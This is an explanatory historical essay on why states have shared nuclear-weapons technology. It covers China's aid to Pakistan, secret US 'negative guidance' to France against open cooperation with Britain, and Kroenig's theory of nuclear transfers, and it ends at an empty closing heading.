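China and India fought a border war in 1962. When India and Pakistan went to war three years later, the United States stopped selling arms to both, and China became Pakistan's main supplier. A Pakistani bomb would force India to plan against two nuclear-armed neighbours. Chinese officials came close to stating this motive in 1991, when they described Pakistan's programme to American diplomats as "defensive" and a "check" on Indian "hegemonism". The risk to China was small, since it had its own bomb and no quarrel with Pakistan. Supplying an old design and some uranium also committed China to much less than a promise to fight for Pakistan would have.

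China's public doctrine made the help easier to justify. Beijing regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one more unequal treaty and held that other countries had the same right to the bomb as China. At a conference in China in November 1992, a minority of the Chinese participants argued that nuclear weapons had prevented direct conflict between Moscow and Washington, and that India and Pakistan deserved the same chance.

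But doctrine cannot explain why China gave Pakistan so much more than it gave other countries. American officials suspected China of selling Argentina and South Africa uranium and heavy water, which some reactors use, without safeguards, the inspections that guard against military use. Those sales earned foreign currency. American analysts thought China's weapons help to Pakistan might be a special case, based on an alliance dating from 1963.

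Pakistan also had technology China wanted. It was giving China some of Europe's best enrichment technology, and it had a record of sharing Western equipment. In the 1960s Pakistan's military apparently let the Chinese examine its American F-104 fighters, in breach of its agreement with the Pentagon. In 1982 CIA officials expected Pakistan to give China similar access to the radar warning equipment on its new F-16s.

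China probably helped Pakistan mainly because of India. American accounts date China's first consent to 1974, before Khan had brought home any centrifuge blueprints. Pakistan's centrifuge technology may explain why China's help grew so large. If Khan reported the 1985 message correctly, China turned its loan of uranium into a gift to thank Pakistan for its assistance.

### Why Washington said so little

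President Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan twice over its nuclear programme, in September 1977 and again in the spring of 1979. The second time he invoked the Symington amendment, which bars American aid to countries with certain uninspected nuclear activities. In December 1979 the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American help to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Deng in Beijing that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Deng claimed China opposed the Pakistani programme, and advised the Americans not to mention it to Pakistan.

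President Ronald Reagan's administration went further, giving Pakistan F-16s, a multi-billion-dollar aid package and a five-year waiver of the Symington amendment. It also knew a good deal about Pakistan's bomb programme. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia that Pakistani agents were trying to have weapon components made abroad. Zia denied it. Walters reported that Zia was either ignorant of what his agents were doing or a "superb and patriotic liar". In October Walters returned with drawings of Chinese-influenced weapon designs, and Zia gave his word of honour that Pakistan would not develop a bomb. The next month Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan of "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances.

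American law gave officials a reason to keep this private. Members of Congress could stop the aid if the evidence became public, and from 1985 the Pressler amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. According to the Wilson Center account, officials feared that a truthful answer from Pakistan would make certification impossible.

Some officials objected. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) includes a memorandum in which Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged Reagan to warn Zia that he could lose American aid if Pakistan enriched uranium beyond 5 percent. Reagan's letter to Zia that September named the 5 percent limit but did not explicitly threaten to cut off aid. In June 1986 Adelman reported that Pakistan had exceeded the limit and that Zia "has lied to us again",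 but Reagan certified Pakistan that year and the next.

Reagan's officials thought that American weapons would make Pakistan feel safe enough to do without nuclear ones, and they pressed other governments to block sensitive exports. Pakistan held off testing until 1998, when India tested first, but it never stopped enriching uranium. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush finally refused to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. He had stronger evidence than Reagan, since American intelligence agencies agreed by then that Pakistan had assembled several nuclear cores, but the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan had also made the decision much easier.

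Washington was nearly as gentle with China, where American companies hoped to sell billions of dollars' worth of reactors. To clear the way for a nuclear trade agreement, Premier Zhao Ziyang said at a White House banquet in January 1984 that China did not engage in proliferation or help other countries develop nuclear weapons. An American official noted in the margin of a cable that this statement did not cover the future. The Chinese said privately that it did, but the Reagan administration never got that in writing. The two governments initialled the agreement that April. Chinese scientists were still working at Kahuta, Pakistan's secret enrichment complex, soon afterwards, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing*. McGoldrick later said Washington had not accused China in public because "this is diplomacy; you don't do that sort of thing" if you want a government to change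 its behaviour.

### What changed after 1992

After China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, any further help with Pakistan's bomb would have breached the treaty. American officials still suspected China of helping around December 1992, when the State Department warned its incoming secretary of China's "continuing activities with Pakistan's nuclear weapons program".

In 1995 a Chinese firm sold Pakistan ring magnets, a centrifuge part. The National Security Archive suggests that the central government may not have controlled the firm. After American protests, China publicly promised on 11 May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities without international safeguards. Intercepted messages published by a Washington Times reporter suggest that the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation was negotiating new deals with Pakistan months later. Nobody has established whether it completed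 them. According to WISE, an American government spokesman said that October that senior officials had not concluded that China had broken its promise.

In 1997 President Bill Clinton certified that China's nuclear policies met the conditions Congress had set, which opened the Chinese market to American reactor companies. Those companies had lobbied hard for the decision, and the administration worded the certification carefully, saying only that it had "no direct evidence" of transfers to Pakistan's uninspected programme since China's promise. A few months later, American intelligence picked up signs that Chinese companies were trying to sell equipment for the Iranian and Pakistani nuclear programmes. Beijing apparently stopped the sales after Washington told it about them, which is better evidence than the certification that China had changed.

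China kept selling Pakistan power reactors, mainly for a site at Chashma. In January 1992 American diplomats asked China to insist on "full-scope" safeguards, which would open all of Pakistan's nuclear sites to inspectors, not only the new reactor. Wu Chengjiang, a Chinese Foreign Ministry expert, replied that the IAEA would inspect the reactor and that the treaty required no more. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that asks for full-scope safeguards. It then sold Pakistan two more reactors for Chashma and claimed that an earlier agreement covered them, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go*. China could not use that argument for a later deal, which was for reactors at a different site.

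Unlike the bomb design and weapons-grade uranium, the power reactors China sold Pakistan at Chashma were civilian and subject to inspection. The sales mainly tested whether China would follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which are weak. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement*, said that nothing in the guidelines prevented the sale of the third Chashma reactor. He added that governments follow them voluntarily and that "there is no enforcement mechanism".

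## Why did the United States help Britain openly and France in secret?

The United States helped Britain with nuclear weapons under a published agreement. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and that October the British government put the text on sale for sixpence as *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). The United States helped France in secret. In August 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, went to California to ask Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, for advice on warheads. According to the American record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger planned to tell any reporters who asked that Galley had merely stopped on his way back from Tahiti.

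Britain and France already had the bomb, and much of the difference in how the United States treated them came from American law. From 1958, the president could share weapon designs with an ally that had made enough progress on its own, but he had to submit the agreement to Congress first. President Dwight Eisenhower submitted one for Britain. Richard Nixon's administration did not want to submit one for France, and looked for kinds of help that Congress would not have to approve.

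### How Britain lost American help and regained it

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to combine their countries' bomb projects, and British scientists went to work at Los Alamos. A year later the two leaders agreed privately that the collaboration should continue after the war. Congress knew little or nothing of these promises in 1946, when it took up Senator Brien McMahon's bill on the control of atomic energy. Restricted Data's *liminal 1946* (2013) traces the bill's "draconian secrecy provision" to changes a committee made in April. The provision created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered the design and manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of fissile material. After President Harry Truman signed the McMahon Act that August, American officials could not give such data to any foreign government, including Britain's.

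British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb anyway. They had a good start because some of their scientists had helped build the American one. Talks on restoring cooperation collapsed in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying, and Britain tested its first bomb off Australia in October 1952. Congress relaxed the law slightly in 1954, allowing Washington to tell allies enough to plan and train for nuclear war, but not how to design a weapon.

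Two things changed in 1957. Britain began testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific. The first tests, in May and June, fell well short of the intended yield, but a bomb tested on 8 November exploded with the force of 1.8 million tons of TNT, roughly 120 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. On 4 October, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket powerful enough to carry a warhead to the United States. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan flew to Washington later in October, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law.

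Sputnik probably prompted that promise, since it gave Eisenhower a reason to pool Western science and frightened Congress enough that it might agree. The British hydrogen bomb cannot have prompted it, because the successful test came two weeks later, in November. The bomb probably mattered more in 1958, when Congress had to decide what an ally must achieve before it could have American designs.

### The "substantial progress" test

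Eisenhower signed the amendment, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958), on 2 July 1958, the day before his government signed the agreement with Britain. Under the amendment, the United States could give another nation fissile material for weapons, non-nuclear weapon parts or weapon design information only if that nation "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The president also had to determine that each transfer would help the common defence without putting it at unreasonable risk. The congressional committee responsible for the bill explained that an ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons in its own plants, and that a few test explosions would not be enough. Britain was the only ally that met this condition in 1958.

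Congress had a sensible reason for the test. An ally with a working arsenal would keep it whether or not the United States helped, so helping it would not create another nuclear state. But the test also gave allies that wanted American help a reason to build a bomb on their own first. An ally without a bomb needed design information most but could get none. If it spent the money on reactors, laboratories and test explosions, it could then ask for American designs that would spare it much of the cost of the next generation of weapons.

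It is hard to show that any government acted on this incentive. France, the obvious candidate, had made its main decisions in the mid-1950s, before the amendment. It tested a bomb in February 1960 but did not receive the reward then. "Substantial progress" was only a minimum requirement, and the president could still refuse an ally that met it.

### What Washington could give Britain

The preamble to the 1958 agreement states that both countries "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", which is the wording of the American law. The table shows what the agreement covered when it came into force.

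| Item | Rule in 1958 |
|---|---|
| Information for defence plans, training and judging enemy nuclear forces | Each side would share what both judged necessary |
| Information for aircraft or missiles compatible with the warheads | The same |
| Information on weapon design and manufacture | Each side would share what it judged necessary to improve the other's weapons |
| Nuclear engine for a submarine | The United States would sell Britain one, and fuel for ten years |
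| Complete nuclear weapons | Neither side could transfer them |
| Anything received, if a third country wanted it | The recipient needed the supplier's permission, unless the supplier had already given that country the same information |

Some members of Parliament thought the agreement gave Britain too little. According to Hansard (1958), George Chetwynd asked Macmillan on 15 July why it did not include warheads, and complained that Britain would have to duplicate American production at its own expense. Macmillan replied that American law still did not allow the United States to transfer complete weapons or their manufactured nuclear components. Britain would have to build its own bombs, but it could now use American designs. In late August, three weeks after the agreement came into force, American officials gave a British team the size, weight, shape and yield of certain American weapons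 and the amount of fissile material in each.

An amendment in 1959 added fissile material and non-nuclear weapon parts. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain traded about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium to the United States for about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of a warhead. The exchange suited Britain because its reactors produced plenty of plutonium but it had only a small enrichment plant. Britain stopped enriching uranium for weapons in the early 1960s.

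The agreement's provisions for physical transfers used to expire after ten years unless the two governments renewed them. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) explains that a 2024 amendment removed this limit, so the whole agreement now continues indefinitely. The amendment also made some of the terms on submarine propulsion reciprocal. Under the 1958 terms, submarine technology and fuel were to go only from the United States to Britain. The two governments now also cooperate against nuclear terrorism under the agreement.

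### Skybolt and Polaris

The 1958 agreement improved Britain's warheads but did not give it a good way to deliver them. In April 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a ballistic missile that had become too expensive and would have sat in fixed sites that the Soviet Union could destroy. Eisenhower had just agreed to let Britain have Skybolt, a missile that the US Air Force was developing for launch from bombers. In a related understanding, Macmillan let American missile submarines use Holy Loch, in Scotland.

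The Skybolt missile failed its early tests while its costs rose, and the United States already had better missiles on land and at sea. In late 1962 President John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to cancel it. The cancellation was a modest setback for the United States, but Britain had no other missile to rely on. Some British politicians suspected that the Americans wanted to force Britain out of the nuclear business, and several State Department officials would have welcomed that outcome.

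Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, that December and asked for Polaris, the missile that American submarines carried. Kennedy agreed to sell it. In return, Britain would assign its submarines to NATO and use them independently only when "supreme national interests" were at stake. Under the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963, Britain bought the missiles and built the submarines and warheads itself. It later bought the successor missile, Trident, on similar terms.

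Kennedy also offered France Polaris. President Charles de Gaulle turned it down in January 1963 because he did not want to put a French force under NATO and because France did not yet have a submarine or warhead for the missile.

### Why three presidents refused France

Eisenhower wanted to share nuclear technology with France, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified papers with commentary by William Burr. But the law prevented it, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, preferred to delay. In 1960, some officials suggested loosening the law for France, but others in the administration objected.

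Kennedy worried mainly about Germany. In May 1961 he wrote to Macmillan that American help for France would make the Germans much more likely to want nuclear weapons eventually (Burr 2011, *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*). American officials also feared that an independent French force might start an arms race in Western Europe or drag the United States into a nuclear war. The Kennedy administration signed a 1961 agreement with France to share some classified information, but it covered matters such as training and military planning, not warhead design.

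President Lyndon Johnson's administration made the refusal formal on 20 April 1964. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told agencies not to contribute to French warheads or to the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. The ban covered equipment sales, joint research, dealings between private companies and anything else that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French programme or identify the United States as a major supplier. In a letter to Bundy about two export cases, Secretary of State Dean Rusk read the directive as a ban on significant help towards "an independent strategic nuclear capability".

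NSAM 294 opposed new "independent" nuclear forces but exempted any that would join a NATO force, follow NATO's targeting plans and act alone only when supreme national interests were at stake. Macmillan had accepted much the same terms at Nassau, and de Gaulle had rejected them. Johnson's government could tolerate a European ally with nuclear weapons if NATO planned their use. In 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command, and the 1961 agreement lapsed.

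### Nixon's change of course

Nixon admired de Gaulle and was lukewarm about non-proliferation. He visited Paris soon after taking office in 1969, and the British defence minister, Denis Healey, guessed that the two presidents had discussed military cooperation. Kissinger denied it, but he and Healey agreed that each government would tell the other if France asked for nuclear help.

In December 1969 France asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. Two months later David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, sent Kissinger a study that identified a presidential directive, NSAM 294, as the main obstacle (*Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard to Kissinger*, 1970). Nixon could change the directive whenever he liked, so he was free to help with most missile technology. Warheads were different because Congress had legislated on them, and this distinction shaped the rest of the programme.

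When Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor, visited Washington in February 1970, he admitted that French missiles might not reach their targets but did not quite ask for help. Within weeks Kissinger told the Pentagon to follow "the President's decision to be forthcoming". Officials then argued for a year. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird would not share a device that steered missiles by the stars, because it could make French missiles accurate enough to attack Soviet missile silos. Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked Kissinger not to help France at all because he feared for the arms talks with Moscow and for relations with Germany.

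In March 1971 Nixon approved what Kissinger called "minimal aid". The United States would help make existing French missiles more reliable, but would not help design new ones. French engineers would send summaries of their technical problems, Americans would reply with advice, and the two sides would meet. That June the French took an American team to see their missile factories near Bordeaux. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, later listed the results for Galley. The Americans had helped the French bond solid fuel to the missile casing, stop corrosion in gas tanks, and fix faulty gyroscopes that could have forced a submarine to surface and check its position by the stars.

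Separate talks on nuclear safety began in June 1972. Officials first briefed the leaders of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They then told the American team that it could explain the principles, but not the details, of the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. The United States and France had promised not to tell anyone else about the talks, but Washington kept the British informed.

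In 1972 the French sought more help, asking about smaller warheads and the next generation of missiles. When Michel Debré, Galley's predecessor, told Kissinger that West Germany should get no nuclear help, Kissinger agreed that the United States would not consciously provide any, though he said it might do so through stupidity. In March 1973 Nixon allowed some further help to France, including advice on protecting missiles from the effects of nuclear explosions. On 1 June, at a summit in Iceland, he offered Pompidou assistance with "no political price", according to the summary in the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*.

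### How negative guidance worked

The French most wanted help with the trigger, the fission bomb that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. They were moving to thermonuclear warheads and needed light ones so that their submarine missiles could fly further. Scowcroft (1973), in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, told Kissinger that help with the trigger was their most urgent need and would save them the most time and money. But U.S. law restricted what Americans could tell them about warheads.

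Galley and Kissinger settled on "negative guidance", which meant that Americans would comment on French ideas without handing over designs of their own. From their conversation in August 1973 and Galley's meeting with Defence Secretary James Schlesinger on 24 September, the plan was as follows:

1. French scientists would develop several designs and test some of them. By August they had tested two different triggers, and both had worked.
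2. Two or three French officials would describe the options to the Americans. Galley offered to show them all of France's atomic data.
3. The Americans would criticise the options. Kissinger compared this to a seminar, in which the French might present three possibilities and hear "That's wrong; that's complicated".
4. The French would drop the bad options and put their money and test explosions into the best one.
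5. Galley's officials would hide where the advice came from, presenting it to their own scientists as a conclusion from that year's tests.

Galley suggested another cover story, telling his people that France had a good intelligence service. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's aide, joked that the Americans would then have to catch a few French spies and put them on trial. Galley also promised "no written trace" of the help, and Schlesinger planned to keep only one file on it in the United States.

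France wanted American help so that it could develop weapons faster. Galley hoped that American help in general would let France make weapons in 1978 or 1979 that it would otherwise make in 1984. A country working alone learns that a warhead design is bad by building and exploding it, which can take years. The Americans had already found many bad designs this way.

### Why officials thought it was legal

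The Atomic Energy Act limited the communication of restricted data. Under the theory of negative guidance, an American who called a French idea a mistake was not communicating American data. Kissinger told Galley that "critiquing your program" did not require congressional approval. When Galley asked whether the same was true of choosing between two triggers, Foster said he thought so.

Schlesinger was less confident. He read Galley the part of the act that let the president share restricted data with an ally if the president found that this posed no unreasonable risk and that the ally was making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. Schlesinger thought the Americans could "probably" give negative guidance without a legal problem but called it "a delicate matter". Scowcroft warned Kissinger that the Pentagon was uneasy about going ahead without a formal finding from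 the president.

The argument was weak. An American who rules out two of three triggers has identified the third, and needs secret American experience to know which two to rule out. Congress had defined restricted data broadly enough to cover information about weapon design in any form, including a spoken "no". Galley called negative guidance invaluable, which strongly suggests that it conveyed something about warhead design.

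The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a smaller problem, because France had tested a bomb before the treaty's cut-off date. Schlesinger called the treaty's limits "obscure". He was more worried that France was still testing in the atmosphere. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had promised in 1963 to stop such tests and not to encourage others to carry them out. If the programme leaked, he wanted to be able to say that it was helping France move its tests underground.

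Nixon probably had a lawful alternative. By 1973 France had been testing bombs for 13 years and had exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1968, so he could plausibly have argued that France had made substantial progress. But he would have had to negotiate a formal agreement and submit it to Congress, as Eisenhower had done for Britain. The Watergate scandal was consuming Nixon's presidency, and Kissinger told Galley that 1973 was "a bad year" for such an agreement.

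An open request would also have caused trouble abroad. Other allies might have asked for the same help, and Nixon had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in his first year in office. France also wanted secrecy because its governments told voters that their nuclear force was entirely French. Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, argues in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that both countries were stretching their public positions, Washington on non-proliferation and Paris on independence.

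### What Kissinger wanted in return

Nixon offered help without political conditions, but Kissinger wanted something political in return. He was annoyed with Western European governments and worried that the European Community would become a bloc opposed to the United States. On 17 August 1973, two weeks before he met Galley, he told Schlesinger and Foster that helping the French was "a totally cynical exercise", according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973). He wanted to make Galley "drool" while giving him very little at first. He also hoped to keep France and Britain competing and thought treating the French better would frighten the British, according to a summary of his 9 August talk with Schlesinger in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'French Nuclear Discussion'* (1973).

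The plan for new help soon stalled. The United States and France quarrelled over the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and an American general told Galley that French policy was removing the political basis for the two countries' understandings. Work on the existing missile programme continued, although the Pentagon planned in March 1974 to slow or freeze it. By the end of that year, Galley's newer requests, including negative guidance, were "essentially dormant". Kissinger revived the relationship under Pompidou's successor, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, but told Schlesinger in February 1975 that they must "dribble this out" to keep their leverage.

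In June 1975 President Gerald Ford authorised more missile help, including some information on missiles that carry several warheads, but not the release of restricted data. Giscard complained in August about the slow pace and asked again for negative guidance, this time on submarines and multiple warheads. That autumn Sonnenfeldt told French officials that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle to such help with the trigger, and that he could promise nothing.

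Secrecy also confused the American government. In September 1975, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the Pentagon had held samples of French warhead materials for nine months, hoping to expose them to an American nuclear test in Nevada. The Pentagon now proposed to do so without telling the French. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt agreed, but warned that an "overenthusiastic" official might leak the result, because all the French needed was confirmation that the materials were acceptable. In giving this warning, they conceded that a simple yes or no could be very useful to a weapon designer, which undercuts the legal theory of negative guidance.

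Their memorandum also describes confusion over a computer sale. France had ordered a powerful American computer for its weapon designers after Kissinger said he would be sympathetic. But NSAM 294 was still in force, and export officials who knew of no later policy refused to approve the sale. IBM was furious because the government had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden, and now a competitor had the order.

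### Ullman's charge and the documents

The programme stayed secret until 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, described it in *Foreign Policy* after interviewing more than 100 former officials. He argued that it had "almost certainly" broken American law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, he based this on the 1958 amendment, which he read as limiting such cooperation to Britain. Ullman conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges had mostly avoided warhead design. He also thought the help had strengthened NATO.

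President George H. W. Bush's administration confirmed the cooperation the same day but denied that it was illegal. It cited the 1961 agreement, which it said the two governments had resumed in 1972 and expanded in 1985. It also objected to the word "covert", because both governments had known about the exchanges and no intelligence operations were involved.

This reply is reasonable for the missile help, because the 1961 agreement covered the operation of delivery systems, but it does not address the charge about warheads. The 1985 amendment allowed some exchanges on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities, but it came a decade after Galley's request. Tertrais writes that the amendment brought the nuclear cooperation into line with American law, which implies that some of the earlier work did not comply. He thinks Washington may have violated the spirit of the law and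 perhaps, at times, the letter.

The documents that Burr published in 2011 support most of Ullman's account, including that the French asked for negative guidance on the trigger in 1973 and that Kissinger was willing to consider it. But they show that the programme began before 1973, when Ullman's sources thought it had started. Nixon made the basic decision in early 1970, and the technical meetings started in 1971, a year earlier than even the Bush administration had said.

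The documents do not show an American giving negative guidance on a warhead, and as of late 1975 the White House was leaning against it. Ullman believed that cooperation was probably most intense under President Jimmy Carter, and Burr suggests that Carter may have approved the guidance. Giscard also mentioned the practice in his memoirs. Americans probably did give such guidance, but perhaps without a clear decision from any president. Ullman's sources doubted that anyone knew what American scientists had told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner.

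### Two kinds of dependence

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The 1958 amendment and a formal agreement that Congress could review | The limited 1961 agreement and presidential decisions; a broader agreement from 1985 |
| Secrecy | Public terms, secret designs | Secret programme until 1989 |
| Conditions | Use for mutual defence; no retransfer without permission; submarines assigned to NATO | Few formal conditions on policy; Kissinger slowed help when relations soured |
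| What the recipient made itself | Warheads and submarines | Warheads, submarines and missiles |

Britain accepted stricter written conditions and got a more reliable supplier. Under the 1958 agreement, either government had to give a year's notice to end the exchange of information, and could not end it within the first ten years. Kissinger could suspend new help to France with a private message. The French had no agreement to cite and could not complain in public without revealing the programme.

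Yet Britain came to depend on the United States far more than France did. It could not easily replace its American missiles, and its warhead designers have worked closely with American ones since 1958. In 2023 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency described the American W93 warhead and Britain's planned replacement as "separate but parallel" projects, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. British prime ministers can still order a launch without American permission.

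Galley told Schlesinger that France had faced the same choice and decided to make everything it needed for its own defence, but he admitted that France depended on American help to avoid false starts. Kissinger expected that help to get the French "over the hump" by 1976. Tertrais writes that, as far as is publicly known, Washington never gave France a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed by itself.

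## When do states share nuclear weapons technology?

American presidents refused for years to help France build nuclear weapons, partly because their officials feared being dragged into a war. Matthew Kroenig built a general theory on such fears. He argues that a new nuclear-armed state causes the most trouble for states that could otherwise send their armies against it, so those states have the strongest reason to withhold help.

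### Kroenig's theory

In a 2010 talk at the Cato Institute, Kroenig defined a state as powerful relative to a potential nuclear state if it could invade that state with ground troops. By this definition, the United States is powerful relative to almost every country, but Pakistan is weak relative to Libya because it could not land an army there.

A powerful state loses several advantages when a weaker one gets the bomb. It can no longer invade without risking nuclear attack, so its threats to invade become less believable. If the new weapon sets off a regional crisis, the powerful state may have to send troops, and until then it must spend money and diplomatic effort to contain the problem. Its promises of protection also give it less influence over an ally that has a bomb, because the ally depends on them less. A weak state has none of these advantages to lose, and it may gain if the bomb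 restrains a stronger rival.

Kroenig derived three predictions from this reasoning:

1. A state is less likely to help a recipient that it has the power to invade, since it would be limiting its own freedom of action.
2. A state is more likely to help a recipient that shares an enemy with it, because the bomb will constrain that enemy.
3. A state that relies on a superpower for protection is less likely to help anyone. Superpowers have interests everywhere, so they oppose the spread of the bomb everywhere and put pressure on suppliers that depend on them.

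Argentina illustrates the third. In 1985 it considered selling Libya reprocessing plants but dropped the idea under American pressure, according to George Michael's review of Kroenig's book in the US Air Force journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

Kroenig tested the predictions on a new dataset of sensitive nuclear transfers between 1951 and 2000. He examined which non-nuclear states received help from states that had nuclear weapons or parts of the fuel cycle. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) reports that all three predictions held, and that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to be suppliers.

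Kroenig's 2009 article in the *American Political Science Review* found no support for economic explanations of nuclear assistance, although many analysts had assumed that poor states sell nuclear technology because they need foreign currency. According to a summary of the result by IGERT, an American graduate training programme, states do sometimes provide nuclear help for economic gain, but not when it would undermine their own security. That version is easier to believe, because suppliers with little to lose may still sell for profit.

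### The trade-off as an inequality

A simple inequality can illustrate the supplier's choice. Kroenig does not use it, and the numbers below are invented. A supplier shares if

G > F + R + P

- G is the expected gain from constraining a rival.
- F is the freedom of action that the supplier itself loses.
- R is the expected harm if the recipient passes the technology on or later turns against the supplier.
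- P is the expected punishment, mostly from a superpower.

Suppose a supplier puts G at 10. It could never have invaded the recipient, so F is only 2. It sees a 20 percent chance of losing 15 from a retransfer or a break, so R is 3, and a 25 percent chance of losing 8 from sanctions, so P is 2. F, R and P add up to 7, which is less than G, so the supplier shares. A second supplier has the same rival and faces the same risks, so its G, R and P are the same, but its army could reach the recipient, so it puts F at 6. Its total is 11, which is more than G, so it refuses.

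Kroenig's three predictions correspond to F, G and P. R is an added term, and is probably the hardest for a government to estimate. Khrushchev promised China a bomb in October 1957, and less than twelve years later the Soviet Union and China were close to war.

### French help to Israel

In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a much larger reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert. Kroenig writes that France also gave Israel a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers watch French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon.

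Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser was an enemy of both France and Israel. It led the Arab states opposed to Israel and aided the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria. France also had little freedom of action to lose by sharing nuclear technology. In 1956 it had joined Britain and Israel in attacking Egypt after Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal, and the campaign's failure showed how far France's military reach had declined.

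The United States had much more to lose than France. It rejected Israel's requests for nuclear help and tried to stop France from providing it. American intelligence warned in 1963 that a regional clash could escalate into one between the superpowers, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, an account of a talk by Kroenig. France and the United States were allies, but they judged an Israeli bomb differently, much as Kroenig's theory predicts.

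Alex Wellerstein, a historian who says he distrusts quantitative models of political choices, reviewed Kroenig's book in 2012 and thought the theory worked exceptionally well for France under Charles de Gaulle. But France made the crucial decision before de Gaulle took power, and he tried to reverse it. Prime Minister Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury had just lost office when the Israeli official Shimon Peres visited him on the morning of 1 October 1957. According to the Center for Israel Education's *September 30, 1957*, Bourgès-Maunoury signed a letter approving the reactor and reprocessing plant, and dated it the previous day so that it would be valid. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on a biography of Peres, mentions an earlier secret agreement to cooperate on weapons research.

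De Gaulle suspended the project in 1960. That November he let the reactor go ahead after Israel promised not to make weapons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. His foreign minister told Washington in December that France would take back any plutonium the reactor produced, according to Transcend Media Service's *U.S. Reveals It Has Known About Israel's Nuclear Program*. France and Israel agreed in 1961 to end their cooperation, though France still helped Israel finish Dimona.

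The prediction about superpower pressure also fits poorly at first. Michael writes that a nuclear-armed France was not vulnerable to such pressure, but when Bourgès-Maunoury signed the letter, France was a NATO member under American protection and would not test a bomb until February 1960. The common enemy explains French policy better than French independence does, though a more cautious prime minister with the same enemy might have refused to sign.

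### Competition for followers

Under Kroenig's theory, a superpower has little reason to share nuclear technology, yet both superpowers began to do so in the 1950s. The political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller think the superpowers were competing for followers. In work summarised in the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), they argue that each superpower led a hierarchy of weaker states and had to keep them loyal.

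Colgan and Miller describe three ways in which rival hierarchies of states affect each other. In "competitive shaming", one leader embarrasses the other into treating its followers better. They argue that Soviet shaming prompted Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of civilian nuclear aid. In "outbidding", a leader tries to offer more than its rival, as the Soviet Union did with its own programme. The rivals may also cooperate, as when the United States and the Soviet Union created the International Atomic Energy Agency because nuclear sharing had begun to endanger their control over weaker states.

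If this argument is right, a state's power may give it a reason to share, because a powerful state has followers it could lose. Their loyalty would add to the gains on the left side of the inequality. Igor Kurchatov's letters of 1954 fit the argument closely, since they presented Soviet help to allies as a response to American help in Western Europe.

Outbidding explains the sample bomb less convincingly. When Moscow promised the bomb in October 1957, Washington was not yet allowed to share weapon designs even with Britain, so there was no American offer to beat. Colgan and Miller present their historical evidence only as a check on whether the argument is plausible.

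### Friends and customers

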